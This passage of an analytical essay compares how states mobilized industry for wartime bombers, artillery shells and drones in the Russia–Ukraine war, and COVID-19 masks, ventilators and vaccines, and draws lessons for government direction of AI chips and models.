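Building another bomber took thousands of hours of work, whereas copying a trained AI model takes minutes. Learning through repetition is therefore relevant mainly to making chips, servers and power equipment. Adapting a model to a new task is more like switching a factory to a new aircraft, which is when Field finds the losses occurred.

Moving computing capacity is much quicker than converting a car plant, so obedience could matter more for existing chips than it did for factories. In the American case, three weeks of compliance was less than 2 per cent of the 42 months. If a government wanted 20,000 chips for defence work and engineers needed three weeks to set them up securely, a three-week argument over terms would double the time.

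A priority system for chips could easily fail as the early American ratings did. If every agency marks its work urgent, a cloud company can't tell which job to run first. Giving each agency a fixed number of chip-hours would avoid this, although chips vary more than steel does, and officials would have to know how many chip-hours were available.

The wartime project most like an AI race was the atomic bomb, because nobody knew in 1942 which method of making the fissile material would work. The American government chose the goal and paid for everything, funding several methods at once and hiring private firms to build the plants. DuPont, a chemical company, agreed to build and run the plutonium works for its costs plus one dollar. Germany's much smaller effort never produced a working reactor.

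## Arms production since 2022

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, both countries have been trying to make more weapons, as have the United States and the European Union. In June 2025 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that Russia, with an economy 25 times smaller than NATO's, could outproduce the alliance, according to Agence Europe's *There’s no defence without a strong defence industry*.

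The comparison is imperfect. Russia is authoritarian, but its president holds more power than its ruling party. Ukraine has private firms and a lively opposition, though it has postponed elections under martial law. The difference in urgency matters more. Russia and Ukraine were fighting, while the United States and most of Europe were only supplying one side. Russia spent about 7 per cent of its GDP on its armed forces in 2024, compared with around 2 per cent in many European countries.

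### Counting shells

The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts* (2026) gives the fullest public estimate of Russian output. American figures come from the army and from a July report by the Pentagon's inspector general, described in Altman's *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (2026). European figures are mostly for capacity, which is what factories could make. Abramovych, reporting for Radio Svoboda, puts the EU's capacity at the start of the war at 300,000 to 400,000 shells a year. The later figures are the European Commission's claims and targets.

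| Millions a year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, output of all rounds of 100 mm and above | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 | – |
| United States, 155 mm shells (monthly rate late in the year × 12) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.43 (March) |
| EU, claimed or planned capacity | – | 0.3–0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4–1.7 | 2.0 | – |

The Russian row includes mortar, tank and rocket rounds. Only 3.4 million of the 7.0 million rounds were howitzer shells, the nearest equivalent of the Western 155 mm shell. NATO (2026) expects its members to have capacity for about four million shells a year by 2027, almost twice the 2025 level, which implies slightly over two million in 2025. On that basis, Russia made at least one and a half times as many howitzer shells as the whole alliance, which is a large lead but much smaller than the one in the table.

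The American production rate for 155mm rounds is also uncertain. An army spokesman gave a rate of 40,000 a month in Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*, but the inspector general found 36,000 in March 2026. Either output fell or the two offices count differently.

There are better reasons to doubt the Russian total of 7.0 million rounds. Russia fires 10,000 to 15,000 rounds a day, or 3.7 to 5.5 million a year. The Estonian service also cites Ukrainian assessments that North Korea supplied about half of what Russia fired in late 2025. If both figures are right, Russia was using fewer than three million of its own rounds a year and storing more than four million. The Estonian service does think Russia is rebuilding its reserves, but in *Explosive growth*, Zayakin (2026) concludes from railway freight records that Russian output still falls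 short of the front's needs. Zayakin also finds that explosives production has tripled since before the war, which is hard to reconcile with a seventeenfold rise in rounds. Some of those rounds may be refurbished old ones, and some may be types the front needs less. Russian output has clearly risen, but the total could be well off.

### How Russia expanded

Russian leaders expected a short war and were slow to see that they needed more shells. In the spring of 2022 their army fired up to 60,000 rounds a day, a rate that would have used up that year's production in 17 days. A stockpile of as many as 20 million rounds, much of it Soviet, gave the government about two years to correct the mistake.

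In July 2022 a new law barred firms from refusing state defence contracts and let the government impose night and weekend work. Arms plants adopted long shifts, many ran around the clock, and they raised wages to attract workers. Officials also used threats. In March 2023 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of the Security Council, read a group of arms managers a wartime telegram in which Stalin threatened factory directors who failed to deliver.

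According to the Estonian service, the growth of 2022 and 2023 came mainly from restarting idle capacity. The owners had little to lose by restarting it because the state owns most of the supply chain. The army pays under 100,000 roubles (about €1,050) for an older type of 152 mm shell, several times less than a Western equivalent costs, and the state subsidises the makers to offset their poor profits. A private company would not have kept spare lines for decades or sold at that price. The soft budget constraint helped the government in this case because everyone knew that shells would be useful.

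Further growth required new investment, which in Russia looks less like a response to orders, since Zayakin dates the expansion of propellant and explosives production to 2020, two years before the invasion. State orders also did not remove the bottlenecks. Only one plant, at Berezniki in the Urals, makes the acid mixture that the gunpowder industry uses.

Imports filled the gap. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated that North Korea delivered 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025, while South Korean intelligence put the total at about 12 million by July 2025. Zayakin trusts the lower estimate because the South Koreans published no evidence. Deliveries seem to have continued, although a Ukrainian intelligence official said that North Korea had run out of shells in 2025. Zayakin traced 59,000 tons of explosive cargo entering through Russia's Far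 East between August 2025 and February 2026. *Russia’s munitions race will be decided by the slowest layer* (2026) therefore recommends judging production, imports and stocks together. On production alone, Russia would have been short of shells in 2023 and perhaps in 2024.

### Europe's missed million

In March 2023, EU governments promised Ukraine one million artillery rounds within 12 months. They delivered a little over half by the deadline and reached one million only towards the end of 2024.

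Part of the delay was political. Governments argued for weeks over whether EU money could buy shells made outside the EU, and the first joint contracts came only in the autumn. Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, said firms were meanwhile exporting about 40 per cent of their output to other customers. The Commission had proposed a power to make firms fill priority orders first, much like the one in the American DPA. Member governments removed it, and the law they passed in July 2023 offered €500 million in subsidies instead.

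Priority orders would have redirected existing shells but would not have built new production lines. Firms wanted multi-year contracts to build those, since a shell factory has few customers once a war ends. Germany signed a framework agreement worth up to €8.5 billion with Rheinmetall, its largest ammunition maker, in June 2024, 28 months after the invasion. That wait was longer than the 18 months Rheinmetall took to build and open a new plant, on which it had broken ground in February 2024.

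### What American money could not hurry

The United States decided faster. Loidolt (2025) reports in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* that the Pentagon received emergency money on 1 May 2022 and ordered new Stinger anti-aircraft missiles within 20 days. The manufacturer did not refuse or sue. But the Pentagon had bought no Stingers for 18 years, suppliers no longer sold some of the parts for the missile's seeker, and most of the workers who could assemble it by hand had retired. The Pentagon later estimated that the first missiles from that order would arrive in mid-2026 at the earliest.

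Loidolt compares four missiles that the US Army manages:

| Missile | American purchases before the invasion | Change in output, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger | None for 18 years | No early increase |
| Javelin (anti-tank) | Line barely active | +14% |
| GMLRS (guided rocket) | Over 26,000 in 2017–21, including foreign orders | +40% |
| PAC-3 MSE (Patriot interceptor) | Over 1,000 in 2015–21 | More than +100% |

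All four received money quickly after the invasion, so Loidolt attributes the differences to what the Pentagon had bought earlier. The PAC-3's maker had started enlarging its factory in 2019. Four cases can't prove this, and the age of the designs may explain part of the differences, since the Stinger entered service in 1981 and this version of the PAC-3 in 2015. Still, the pattern fits Loidolt's view that steady orders keep suppliers in business and reveal obsolete parts before a crisis.

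Artillery shells should have been easier to produce because their design is simple. The army set a goal of 100,000 shells a month by October 2025, up from 14,000, and was counting on a new General Dynamics plant in Mesquite, Texas, to make the metal bodies for 30,000 of them. It placed the order in November 2022 without inviting competing bids, and accepted a plan to adapt machines built for an older shell because they were already available. The plant opened in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not made one body that met the specifications. *The Army gave General Dynamics $533M to build an artillery plant* (Coburn, 2026) describes assembly robots that kept failing.

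Fear of not being paid can't explain this failure, because the government had provided the money in advance. The army took a risk to save time, and the plan failed. Its other plants can supply parts for only 71,000 shells a month. In August 2025, the army awarded a further contract, for a $635 million shell complex in Iowa (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). It now expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but it will need enough shell bodies to use that capacity.

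### Ukraine's drones and Russia's answer

Short of shells, Ukrainian soldiers began fitting explosives to small racing drones, which a pilot steers through a video headset. The Ukrainian government says production of these drones rose from about 20,000 a month in January 2024 to about 200,000 a month a year later. Ukraine made roughly 2.2 million drones of all kinds in 2024. The number of Ukrainian drone makers grew from a handful before the invasion to around 500 by 2025.

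The government helped mainly by making the business worth entering. In 2023 it simplified approval of new models, dropped import duties on parts and let makers earn up to 25 per cent profit on state orders. Many units also bought directly from workshops, using their own budgets or donated money. If Russian jamming brought down a batch, the pilots could tell the engineers the same day, and the next batch might use another radio frequency.

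Later the state built this feedback into its purchasing. A unit uploads video of a hit, and officials check it and award points. The unit spends the points in an online catalogue, and the government pays the maker. A firm whose drones fail loses orders, and no ministry has to judge the design. The process also addresses the problem of false reports, because commanders see a video and the people who choose the drones will fly them.

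The system has drawbacks. Hundreds of small firms produce incompatible models of uneven quality, and most depend on Chinese motors, batteries or electronics. By 2025 the industry could make far more than the government could afford to buy, so output was limited by funding rather than by the firms' initiative.

Russia, by contrast, bought long-range Shahed attack drones from Iran in 2022, then obtained the design and built a large factory at Alabuga, in Tatarstan. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia now makes 10,000 drones a month to wear down air defences, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. Katola's (2026) *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* reports that the Russian order for 2026 exceeds 100,000. The two figures agree, but both come from the same agency. They also aren't comparable with Ukraine's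 200,000 a month, because a Shahed can cost a hundred times as much as a small drone, though the Russian total probably includes cheap decoys.

Russia also learned to use small drones. Volunteer groups made many of the early ones, and the defence ministry then took up models that worked, ordered them in bulk and created an elite unit, Rubikon, to test methods and train others. Russian forces were the first to make large-scale use of drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot stop, and Ukrainian firms had to copy them. ComplexDiscovery, summarizing the Estonian intelligence yearbook, reports that Russia is forming nearly 190 battalions for unmanned systems. An authoritarian state could evidently spread a good idea quickly once it had worked at the front.

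### The United States after the war with Iran

War with Iran in 2026 put the United States under more pressure than supplying Ukraine had. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reported that the war had strained American stocks of interceptor missiles. On 11 June, President Trump invoked the DPA for munitions. His memorandum allowed for voluntary agreements, which protect competitors from antitrust law when they cooperate, but it did not order any firm to produce.

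For example, two missile makers might each plan to buy 1,000 rocket motors from a supplier that can make only 1,200. If they discuss who should go first, they risk prosecution for dividing up a market. Under a voluntary agreement, they can share their schedules in front of officials, find the shortage early and perhaps pay jointly for a second supplier. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said firms could "essentially collude" (Roque 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). He had been pressing for the measure for nine months, even though the president already had the power to use it.

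The memorandum has contributed little to deliveries so far, because the missiles that reached the army in 2026 came from orders placed and factories built in earlier years. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 PAC-3 MSE interceptors in 2025, and agreed in January 2026, before the memorandum, to work towards 2,000 a year over seven years. The Pentagon is also investing $1 billion in the rocket-motor business of L3Harris, another arms maker.

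In November the US government's audit office found that the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements (Peck, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*, 2026). A contractor making a new 120mm tank shell for the US Army had delivered 1.5 per cent of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026 (Peck, *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell*, 2026). The DPA's record gives limited grounds for optimism. The Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* finds that the law has filled gaps in emergencies, but that hardly anyone has studied whether it enlarges whole industries.

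### Which products suited which system

Russia was well placed to increase shell production because the design was decades old, the state owned spare factories, and it could run them at a loss. But regime type is only part of the explanation, because Ukraine has also increased production, and has done so under bombardment. Two years ago it made very few shells. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine Solved Its Artillery Problem* that it now makes about half of the roughly one million it needs each year. This suggests that a lack of urgency held back the United States and Europe at least as much as private ownership did.

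Small drones suited Ukraine's many competing firms, because the best design changed every few months and pilots could judge a new one within days. Long-range drones suited Russia once Iran had supplied a design worth copying in bulk. Countries that had kept ordering interceptors in peacetime were best placed to produce them, and new powers and money did not make up for years without orders.

AI firms make more than one of these kinds of product. Adapting a released model to a military task resembles the drone business, because users can test each version immediately. A government short of advanced chips is in a position more like the Pentagon's with Stingers, because it depends on a few specialized suppliers and on what it ordered years earlier.

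## Masks, ventilators and vaccines in the COVID-19 pandemic

In early 2020, China and the United States needed the same medical products within weeks of each other. Masks were simple to make, ventilators were complicated but well understood, and a vaccine did not yet exist. The pandemic therefore shows how quickly each country mobilized firms for tasks of increasing difficulty. The main dates, all in 2020, were:

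| | Recognition | Decision | Firms start | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, China | Leaders 14 January, public 20 January | Promise to buy all output, by mid-February | Early February | 116 million a day on 29 February |
| Masks, US | Health emergency 31 January, national emergency 13 March | First orders 12 and 21 March | Weeks before the orders | To the stockpile from late April |
| Ventilators, US | As for masks | DPA order 27 March, contract 8 April | By 20 March | First on 17 April, 30,000 by early September |
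| Vaccines, US | As for masks | Operation Warp Speed, 15 May | January | First authorization 11 December |
| Vaccines, China | As for masks | State research programme, early 2020 | Early 2020 | First general approval 30 December |

American firms had started work on masks, ventilators and vaccines before the government placed its main orders, so stronger powers to compel them would have saved almost no time in getting them to comply.

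### Early warnings in Wuhan

A Chinese company had sequenced the new virus by 26 December 2019, according to a Chinese news report cited in the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020). The next day, a Wuhan doctor told superiors about three sick members of one family, a sign that the disease could spread between people. On 30 December the city's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals, and somebody leaked them within minutes. A Chinese news site reported the leak, an American disease-alert service posted a translation, and the World Health Organization learned of the outbreak from that post rather than from Beijing.

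Officials then tried to stop the news from spreading. Police reprimanded at least eight people for "spreading rumors", and national television broadcast the punishments on 2 January. A political scientist quoted in *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (Associated Press, 2020) said that doctors in Wuhan were afraid. City officials announced no new infections between 3 and 16 January, during which Wuhan hosted two large political meetings. On 11 January they cut the total from 59 to 41.

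The national disease-control centre was no better informed. Internal bulletins show that it registered no cases from 5 to 17 January, while hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals around the country. A case counted only if the patient tested positive and a laboratory in Beijing sequenced the sample. In Shenzhen, a team confirmed six infections in one family on 12 January and told disease-control offices at every level, but the city did not record its first case until a week later.

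A case in Thailand on 13 January, which Chinese officials could not keep quiet, finally alarmed the leadership. The next day the health minister told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference to prepare for a pandemic. The government sent out test kits and relaxed the definition of a case, and Wuhan's daily case count rose from 4 on 17 January to 136 on 19 January. President Xi Jinping warned the public only on 20 January, after almost a week of silence during which more than 3,000 people caught the virus, according to the Associated Press. The lockdown of Wuhan began on 23 January.

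This is strong evidence of information distortion, but fear of punishment does not explain the whole delay. The Associated Press could not establish whether local officials failed to report cases or national officials failed to record them. Wuhan's mayor said the law barred the city from disclosing information without permission. Two expert teams from Beijing also missed the danger, partly because they looked only for severe pneumonia in people who had visited one seafood market, a scientific mistake that could have happened in a democracy.

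Secrecy also delayed the release of the virus's genome, which laboratories abroad needed to design tests and vaccines. At least three more Chinese teams had sequenced it by 5 January. One of them published it on 11 January, before the authorities did, and officials in Shanghai closed that team's laboratory the next day.

### What a week was worth

Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, estimated what an earlier response would have achieved. Their model sorts the people of 340 cities into four groups: those who can catch the virus, those infected but not yet infectious, those who are infectious, and those who have recovered or gone into isolation. It uses phone-location data to measure travel between cities.

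In the model, China would have had 66 per cent fewer cases by the end of February if it had acted one week earlier, 86 per cent fewer with two weeks and 95 per cent fewer with three. Acting a week later would have tripled the number. Simple exponential growth gives similar results: if cases triple every week, acting one, two or three weeks earlier reduces them by 67, 89 or 96 per cent. At that rate, the six days between the teleconference and Xi's warning account for about 60 per cent of the cases.

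A second model, in *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China*, gives slightly smaller effects of 57 per cent for one week and 93 per cent for three. The three-week figures are an unrealistic standard, though, because Wuhan had announced only 27 cases three weeks before the lockdown, and few governments would have closed a city of 11 million people on that evidence.

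Lai and colleagues also estimated that there would have been five times as many cases without early detection and isolation of patients, and 2.6 times as many without limits on contact. In its review of their paper, *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, the Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium warns that the model may exaggerate the effect of detection and isolation, because it assumes that patients infect nobody once officials have found them. Even so, finding cases appears to have been at least as useful as confining people. China was very good at detection once its leaders wanted to know the numbers, and the average time from first symptoms to a confirmed test fell from 12 days to 3 by early February.

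### Lost weeks in Washington

American officials could see by mid-January that patients were overwhelming hospitals in Wuhan's province, and American newspapers were free to report it. The Associated Press examined federal purchasing records and found that agencies largely waited until mid-March to order masks and ventilators in bulk (*U.S. 'wasted' two months before preparing for the coronavirus pandemic*, 2020). President Trump said on 30 January that the virus was "very well under control". On 7 February the secretary of state announced that the government had flown nearly 18 tons of donated masks, gowns and other supplies to China.

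This delay came from the executive branch, where one person could have made the decision, and not from Congress. All three veto players agreed quickly on funding. The White House asked for $2.5 billion on 24 February, and ten days later Congress passed a bill providing $8.3 billion.

The government also lacked good information about infections at home because its first test failed. *CDC’s Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave the work on the test to a research laboratory with two or three scientists. The laboratory's lead scientist asked for about 20 more staff and got 13, some of them part-time. Under pressure to hurry, the CDC had one facility make both the test chemicals and the viral material used to check them, which risked contamination.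 It then shipped kits before finishing quality control.

Some state and local laboratories could not get the kits to work, and a reliable version came only in late February. Until then, the CDC's own laboratory was the only one in the country able to test patients. NPR's *CDC Report* describes an internal review which found that laboratory officials knew of the high failure rate and sent the kits out anyway. So an American agency also distributed a defective product despite bad news from its own staff. The CDC had relied on a single design for the national response, although private and university laboratories could have developed others. South Korea, another democracy, approved a company's test in early February and soon had several firms making tests.

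### Masks

China's official figures make the increase in its mask production look larger than it was because they start from a holiday low. *Mask production in China resumes 60% capacity* (2020), from the state news agency Xinhua, put output at just over 10 million a day on 2 February, when many workers were still away for the Lunar New Year. Xinhua's *China's daily mask output exceeds 110 million units* (2020) gave 116 million for 29 February, twelve times the figure for the start of the month. Output before the epidemic was 20 million a day, so production had risen to nearly six times its normal level.

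Chinese customs data support the claim of a large expansion. In April, exports of masks and respirators reached nearly twice their pre-pandemic level, according to *How COVID-19 Medical Supply Shortages Led to Extraordinary Trade and Industrial Policy* (Bown, 2022). By early March, the government was reporting daily output of about 100 million ordinary masks but only about 1.6 million N95 masks, the tight-fitting kind that hospital staff most needed.

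The government achieved this increase mainly by providing money and demand. Le, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *China Cranks Up Mask Production Despite Shortage of Raw Materials, Labor*, report that it promised to buy as many masks as firms could make, and that about 3,000 companies in different industries began producing masks and other medical goods. Firms could therefore buy machines without worrying about unsold masks.

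BYD, a private carmaker, assigned 3,000 engineers to mask production, according to the South China Morning Post's *China boosts face mask production capacity by 450 per cent*. Mask machines were scarce, so BYD designed its own and made about 90 per cent of the 1,300 or more parts in each. Yicai Global's *Chinese Car Maker BYD Starts Engine on Mask Production* reports that the first masks came off the line on 17 February. Within a month the company had 100 lines, each able to make 50,000 masks a day.

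SAIC-GM-Wuling, a joint venture with General Motors, set up 14 production lines to make 1.7 million masks a day, as Bloomberg's *Chinese Carmakers Are Now Making Face Masks, Prompted by Coronavirus* reported. The filter fabric in masks had become so scarce that one manufacturer reported a fivefold price rise. Sinopec, a state oil company, built lines to make the fabric and sold it to designated mask makers without raising the price, according to Beijing Review (2020), a state magazine. A state firm could accept a lower profit to relieve a shortage, much as Russia's ammunition makers did.

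Other government measures slowed production. Roadblocks held up raw materials, and one mask maker could not get ear loops because shipments out of Guangdong province were restricted. A fabric maker had only 400 of its 2,000 workers. While factories recovered, China bought masks abroad. ChinaFile's *Why Can't You Buy a Mask?* reports that China imported 730 million masks between 24 January and 11 February, or about 38 million a day, which was more than its own mobilized factories were making at the time.

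Those purchases, and a fall in Chinese exports, left less for everyone else. The American stockpile had held about 13 million N95 masks, and by the end of March the government had given out about 90 per cent of them. A senior health official estimated that the country would need 3.5 billion. The government placed its first order with 3M, the largest American maker, on 12 March, for only $4.8 million. A $173 million order followed on 21 March but did not require deliveries to the stockpile before the end of April. States bid against one another and against federal agencies for the available supply.

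3M had kept spare machinery after the SARS epidemic of 2003 and started using it in January. By late March it was making about 35 million N95 masks a month in the United States, or 1.2 million a day, not far below the official figure for all of China. China's great advantage was in ordinary masks. American carmakers converted on a much smaller scale. Fiat Chrysler planned to make more than a million masks a month, according to the World Economic Forum's *How carmakers around the world are churning out ventilators and masks* (2020). BYD's lines could in principle produce that many in five hours.

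One of the quickest American measures was a rule change in March that let hospitals use industrial N95 masks. Before the pandemic, industry used more than 95 per cent of the country's N95 masks, to protect workers from dust and chemicals. The change made existing supplies available to hospitals without any new factory. The equivalent for AI might be to let an agency use a commercial model that its security rules had excluded.

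### Ventilators

On 20 March, General Motors (GM) and Ventec, a small ventilator maker near Seattle, announced that they were working together. A week later, President Trump used the DPA to order GM to make ventilators, which the company had already said it was doing. The order did not set a price or quantity. A contract on 8 April set both, with GM to supply 30,000 machines for $489 million, or about $16,300 each.

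GM delivered the first ventilators on 17 April from a converted electronics plant in Indiana. It completed the contract around the start of September, five months after the order. This was a large increase over Ventec's earlier output of at most a few hundred machines a month. GM could manage it because Ventec already had an approved design, and GM was good at finding suppliers and organizing assembly lines.

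Most of the ventilators arrived too late for the emergency that prompted the order. New York's first wave peaked in April, and doctors were learning to treat many patients without them. By August the federal stockpile had sent out only about 15,000 ventilators from all manufacturers. By September it held nearly 120,000, and the government had cancelled some of its remaining orders. The spares were a sort of insurance, since officials in March could not have known how few they would need.

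Acting earlier would have cost the US government less. It had paid Respironics, a company owned by the Dutch group Philips, $13.8 million since 2014 to develop a simple ventilator for the stockpile. In September 2019 the government ordered 10,000 of them for $32.8 million, or about $3,300 each, but the contract allowed delivery as late as 2022, and none had arrived when the pandemic began.

### Operation Warp Speed

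The vaccine programme had a much harder task, because nobody knew which design would work. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced on 15 May 2020, joined the health and defence departments under a pharmaceutical executive and an army general. It supported six vaccines, two from each of three technologies:

- **Messenger RNA (mRNA)**, from Moderna and from Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech, gives the body's cells instructions to make a protein found on the virus.
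- **Viral vectors**, from Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, carry similar instructions inside a harmless virus.
- **Protein vaccines**, from Novavax and from Sanofi with GSK, contain the protein itself.

Backing a variety of technologies raised the chance that at least one vaccine would work. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of the six vaccines has a 40 per cent chance of success. If all six depend on one technology that either works or doesn't, the chance that at least one works is also 40 per cent. If the six are split among three independent technologies, each of which works or fails as a whole, the chance is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. If all six are fully independent, it is 95 per cent.

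The programme also paid companies to manufacture before they had trial results. Normally a firm waits, because a failed trial would make the factory and its stock worthless. The government took over that risk, and promised to buy doses of any vaccine that regulators authorized. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but in July it signed a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses, payable only if the vaccine won authorization. By the end of August, the announced contracts for the six vaccines totalled nearly $11 billion. The Congressional Budget Office later put the health department's spending on COVID-19 vaccines at about $19 billion by March 2021.

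Officials used compulsion to clear bottlenecks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that officials had put Defense Production Act priority ratings on 18 supply contracts by December 2020. Army engineers oversaw factory expansions, and the State Department hurried visas for foreign technicians. Because vaccines had priority, a contractor for Horizon Therapeutics had to give them factory time, and Horizon ran short of a drug for a serious eye disease.

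Half of the six vaccines that the American government backed were ready in time. Regulators authorized the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020, exactly 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. They authorized Moderna's a week later and Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021. Novavax's was not authorized until July 2022, and the AstraZeneca and Sanofi vaccines never reached the American public.

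Manufacturing was slower than planned. The original goal was 300 million doses by January 2021, but the GAO found that companies had released 63.7 million by the end of that month. At a contractor's plant in Baltimore, workers contaminated about 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with an ingredient from AstraZeneca's.

The time the programme saved is also hard to estimate. Moderna gave its first trial dose on 16 March, two months before Warp Speed began, using a design it had developed with government scientists. The US military had funded the company's mRNA work since 2013. Pfizer might have reached authorization at about the same time without the programme. The programme's clearest contribution was to have doses and delivery arrangements ready when trials ended.

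### China's vaccines

China also backed several technologies at once, and its leading firms were about as fast. Sinopharm, a state company, and Sinovac, a private one, used the old method of growing the virus and killing it. They began trials in April 2020 and gave doses to selected groups from July, before large trials had shown whether the vaccines worked. Because China had succeeded in stopping infections, the companies had to run the large trials abroad.

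| Vaccine | Approval | Efficacy against symptomatic illness |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech (mRNA) | US, 11 December 2020 | 95% |
| Moderna (mRNA) | US, 18 December 2020 | 94% |
| Sinopharm, Beijing (inactivated) | China, 30 December 2020 | 78–79% |
| Sinovac (inactivated) | China, 5 February 2021 | 51% in Brazil, 84% in Turkey |

The trials took place in different countries and counted mild cases differently, so the percentages are not exactly comparable. The gap was smaller for severe illness. In Hong Kong, which used both types, two doses of Sinovac prevented about 70 per cent of severe or fatal cases among people over 60, and two doses of BioNTech prevented 89 per cent. After three doses, both gave very high protection.

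China produced its vaccines in enormous quantities and had given a billion doses by June 2021. By the end of that year, about 85 per cent of its people had completed an initial course, compared with a little over 60 per cent of Americans. But it was slow to obtain the better technology. Fosun, a Chinese company, acquired the right to sell BioNTech's vaccine in China in March 2020, the same week Pfizer announced its partnership with BioNTech. Hong Kong and Macau used the vaccine, but mainland regulators never approved it for general use. In late 2022 they allowed it only for some foreign residents.

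China approved its first domestic mRNA vaccine, made by CSPC, for emergency use in March 2023, 27 months after the United States authorized Pfizer's. Regulators did not fully explain in public why they rejected the BioNTech vaccine, but many observers suspected that officials wanted a Chinese product to succeed first. If so, the delay came from a political decision, since a willing company already had the licence for BioNTech's vaccine.

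### Known products and new ones

China expanded mask production much faster than the United States once its leaders had recognized the threat. It had the factories, machine builders and raw materials, and a guaranteed buyer brought thousands of firms into the market. Some of this advantage came from manufacturing strength rather than party rule, since China already made about half the world's masks. Both countries had a usable vaccine within three weeks of each other, but the American programme's was more effective.

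European companies and researchers contributed to that success. BioNTech is German and received German government support. AstraZeneca is British-Swedish, and its vaccine came from the University of Oxford. The United States benefited from buying foreign inventions early and in bulk. The European Union didn't sign a contract for the BioNTech vaccine until November 2020, nearly four months after the United States, so liberal-market states also differed greatly in how fast they decided.

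Installing an existing AI model in thousands of offices is closer to the mask problem, and a government could speed it up by promising to pay. Developing a new method for making AI systems reliable would be more like developing an mRNA vaccine. A government could fund several approaches and buy computing time before knowing which would work, but it would depend on research started years earlier. Software also has no standard equivalent of a large vaccine trial, so officials might not know when a system was ready.

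### Changing course

Under its zero-COVID policy, China tried to eliminate every outbreak through mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns. The policy was very successful at first, and officials reported fewer than 5,000 deaths in the first two years. The Omicron variant spread much faster, which made the policy far more disruptive. Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months under lockdown in spring 2022, and many struggled to get food.

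The government could have used the time to protect older people, but in March 2022 only about half of those over 80 had received two doses. Early campaigns had concentrated on working-age adults, and many older people feared side effects. Party control did not overcome this reluctance. In July 2022 the city of Beijing announced that people would have to be vaccinated to enter many public places, but complaints led it to drop the rule within about two days.

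Protests spread across Chinese cities in late November 2022, after a fire in Urumqi killed ten people and many blamed lockdown barriers for the deaths. On 7 December the government abandoned most restrictions, nearly three years after the lockdown of Wuhan. It gave hospitals almost no time to prepare, and only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster. Officials reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks. Researchers who used university obituaries and internet searches estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January.

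In the United States, distrust limited the benefits of a vaccine that had arrived quickly. Kunce and Kania note that confidence in institutions directly affected whether people agreed to be vaccinated. About 70 per cent of Americans eventually completed an initial course. KFF, a health-research organization, estimated that vaccination could have prevented 234,000 American deaths between June 2021 and March 2022. The government tried to require vaccination or regular testing at large employers, but the Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022.

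Even by the estimate of 1.87 million deaths, China lost about 1.3 people per thousand in its reopening wave, while the United States recorded more than 3 COVID-19 deaths per thousand over the whole pandemic. The American population is older on average, which explains part of the difference. China's early use of its power to stop movement probably saved many lives. But its leaders kept using that power for two years after vaccines became available, then reopened in winter with millions of old people poorly protected.

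## Evaluations of state-directed technology programmes

China's zero-COVID policy showed the harm of keeping to a plan for too long, but persistence could be an advantage in a technological race, and Chinese leaders think it is. President Xi Jinping said in a 2016 speech to scientists and engineers that China's greatest advantage was a socialist system that could concentrate its efforts on big things. Economists have tested parts of this claim, although *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) describes the systematic study of China's industrial policy as still in its infancy.

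### A system modelled on the bomb

The new whole-of-nation system revives the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and a satellite. Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, explains that China in the 1950s was too poor to fund more than a few projects. From 1962 a commission of top leaders ran them directly and could call on people and materials from across the state. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964, four years after its Soviet advisers had left, and a hydrogen bomb 32 months later. The same step had taken the United States more than seven years, but Chinese physicists knew from the start that both weapons were possible. The programme was better at research than at production, and China built few of the weapons at first.

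The party began promoting the revived approach in 2019. In March 2023 it set up a Central Science and Technology Commission, much like the commission of 1962, to run it. Unlike in 1962, China now has a large private sector, which the government tries to enlist through incentives, regulation and political pressure.

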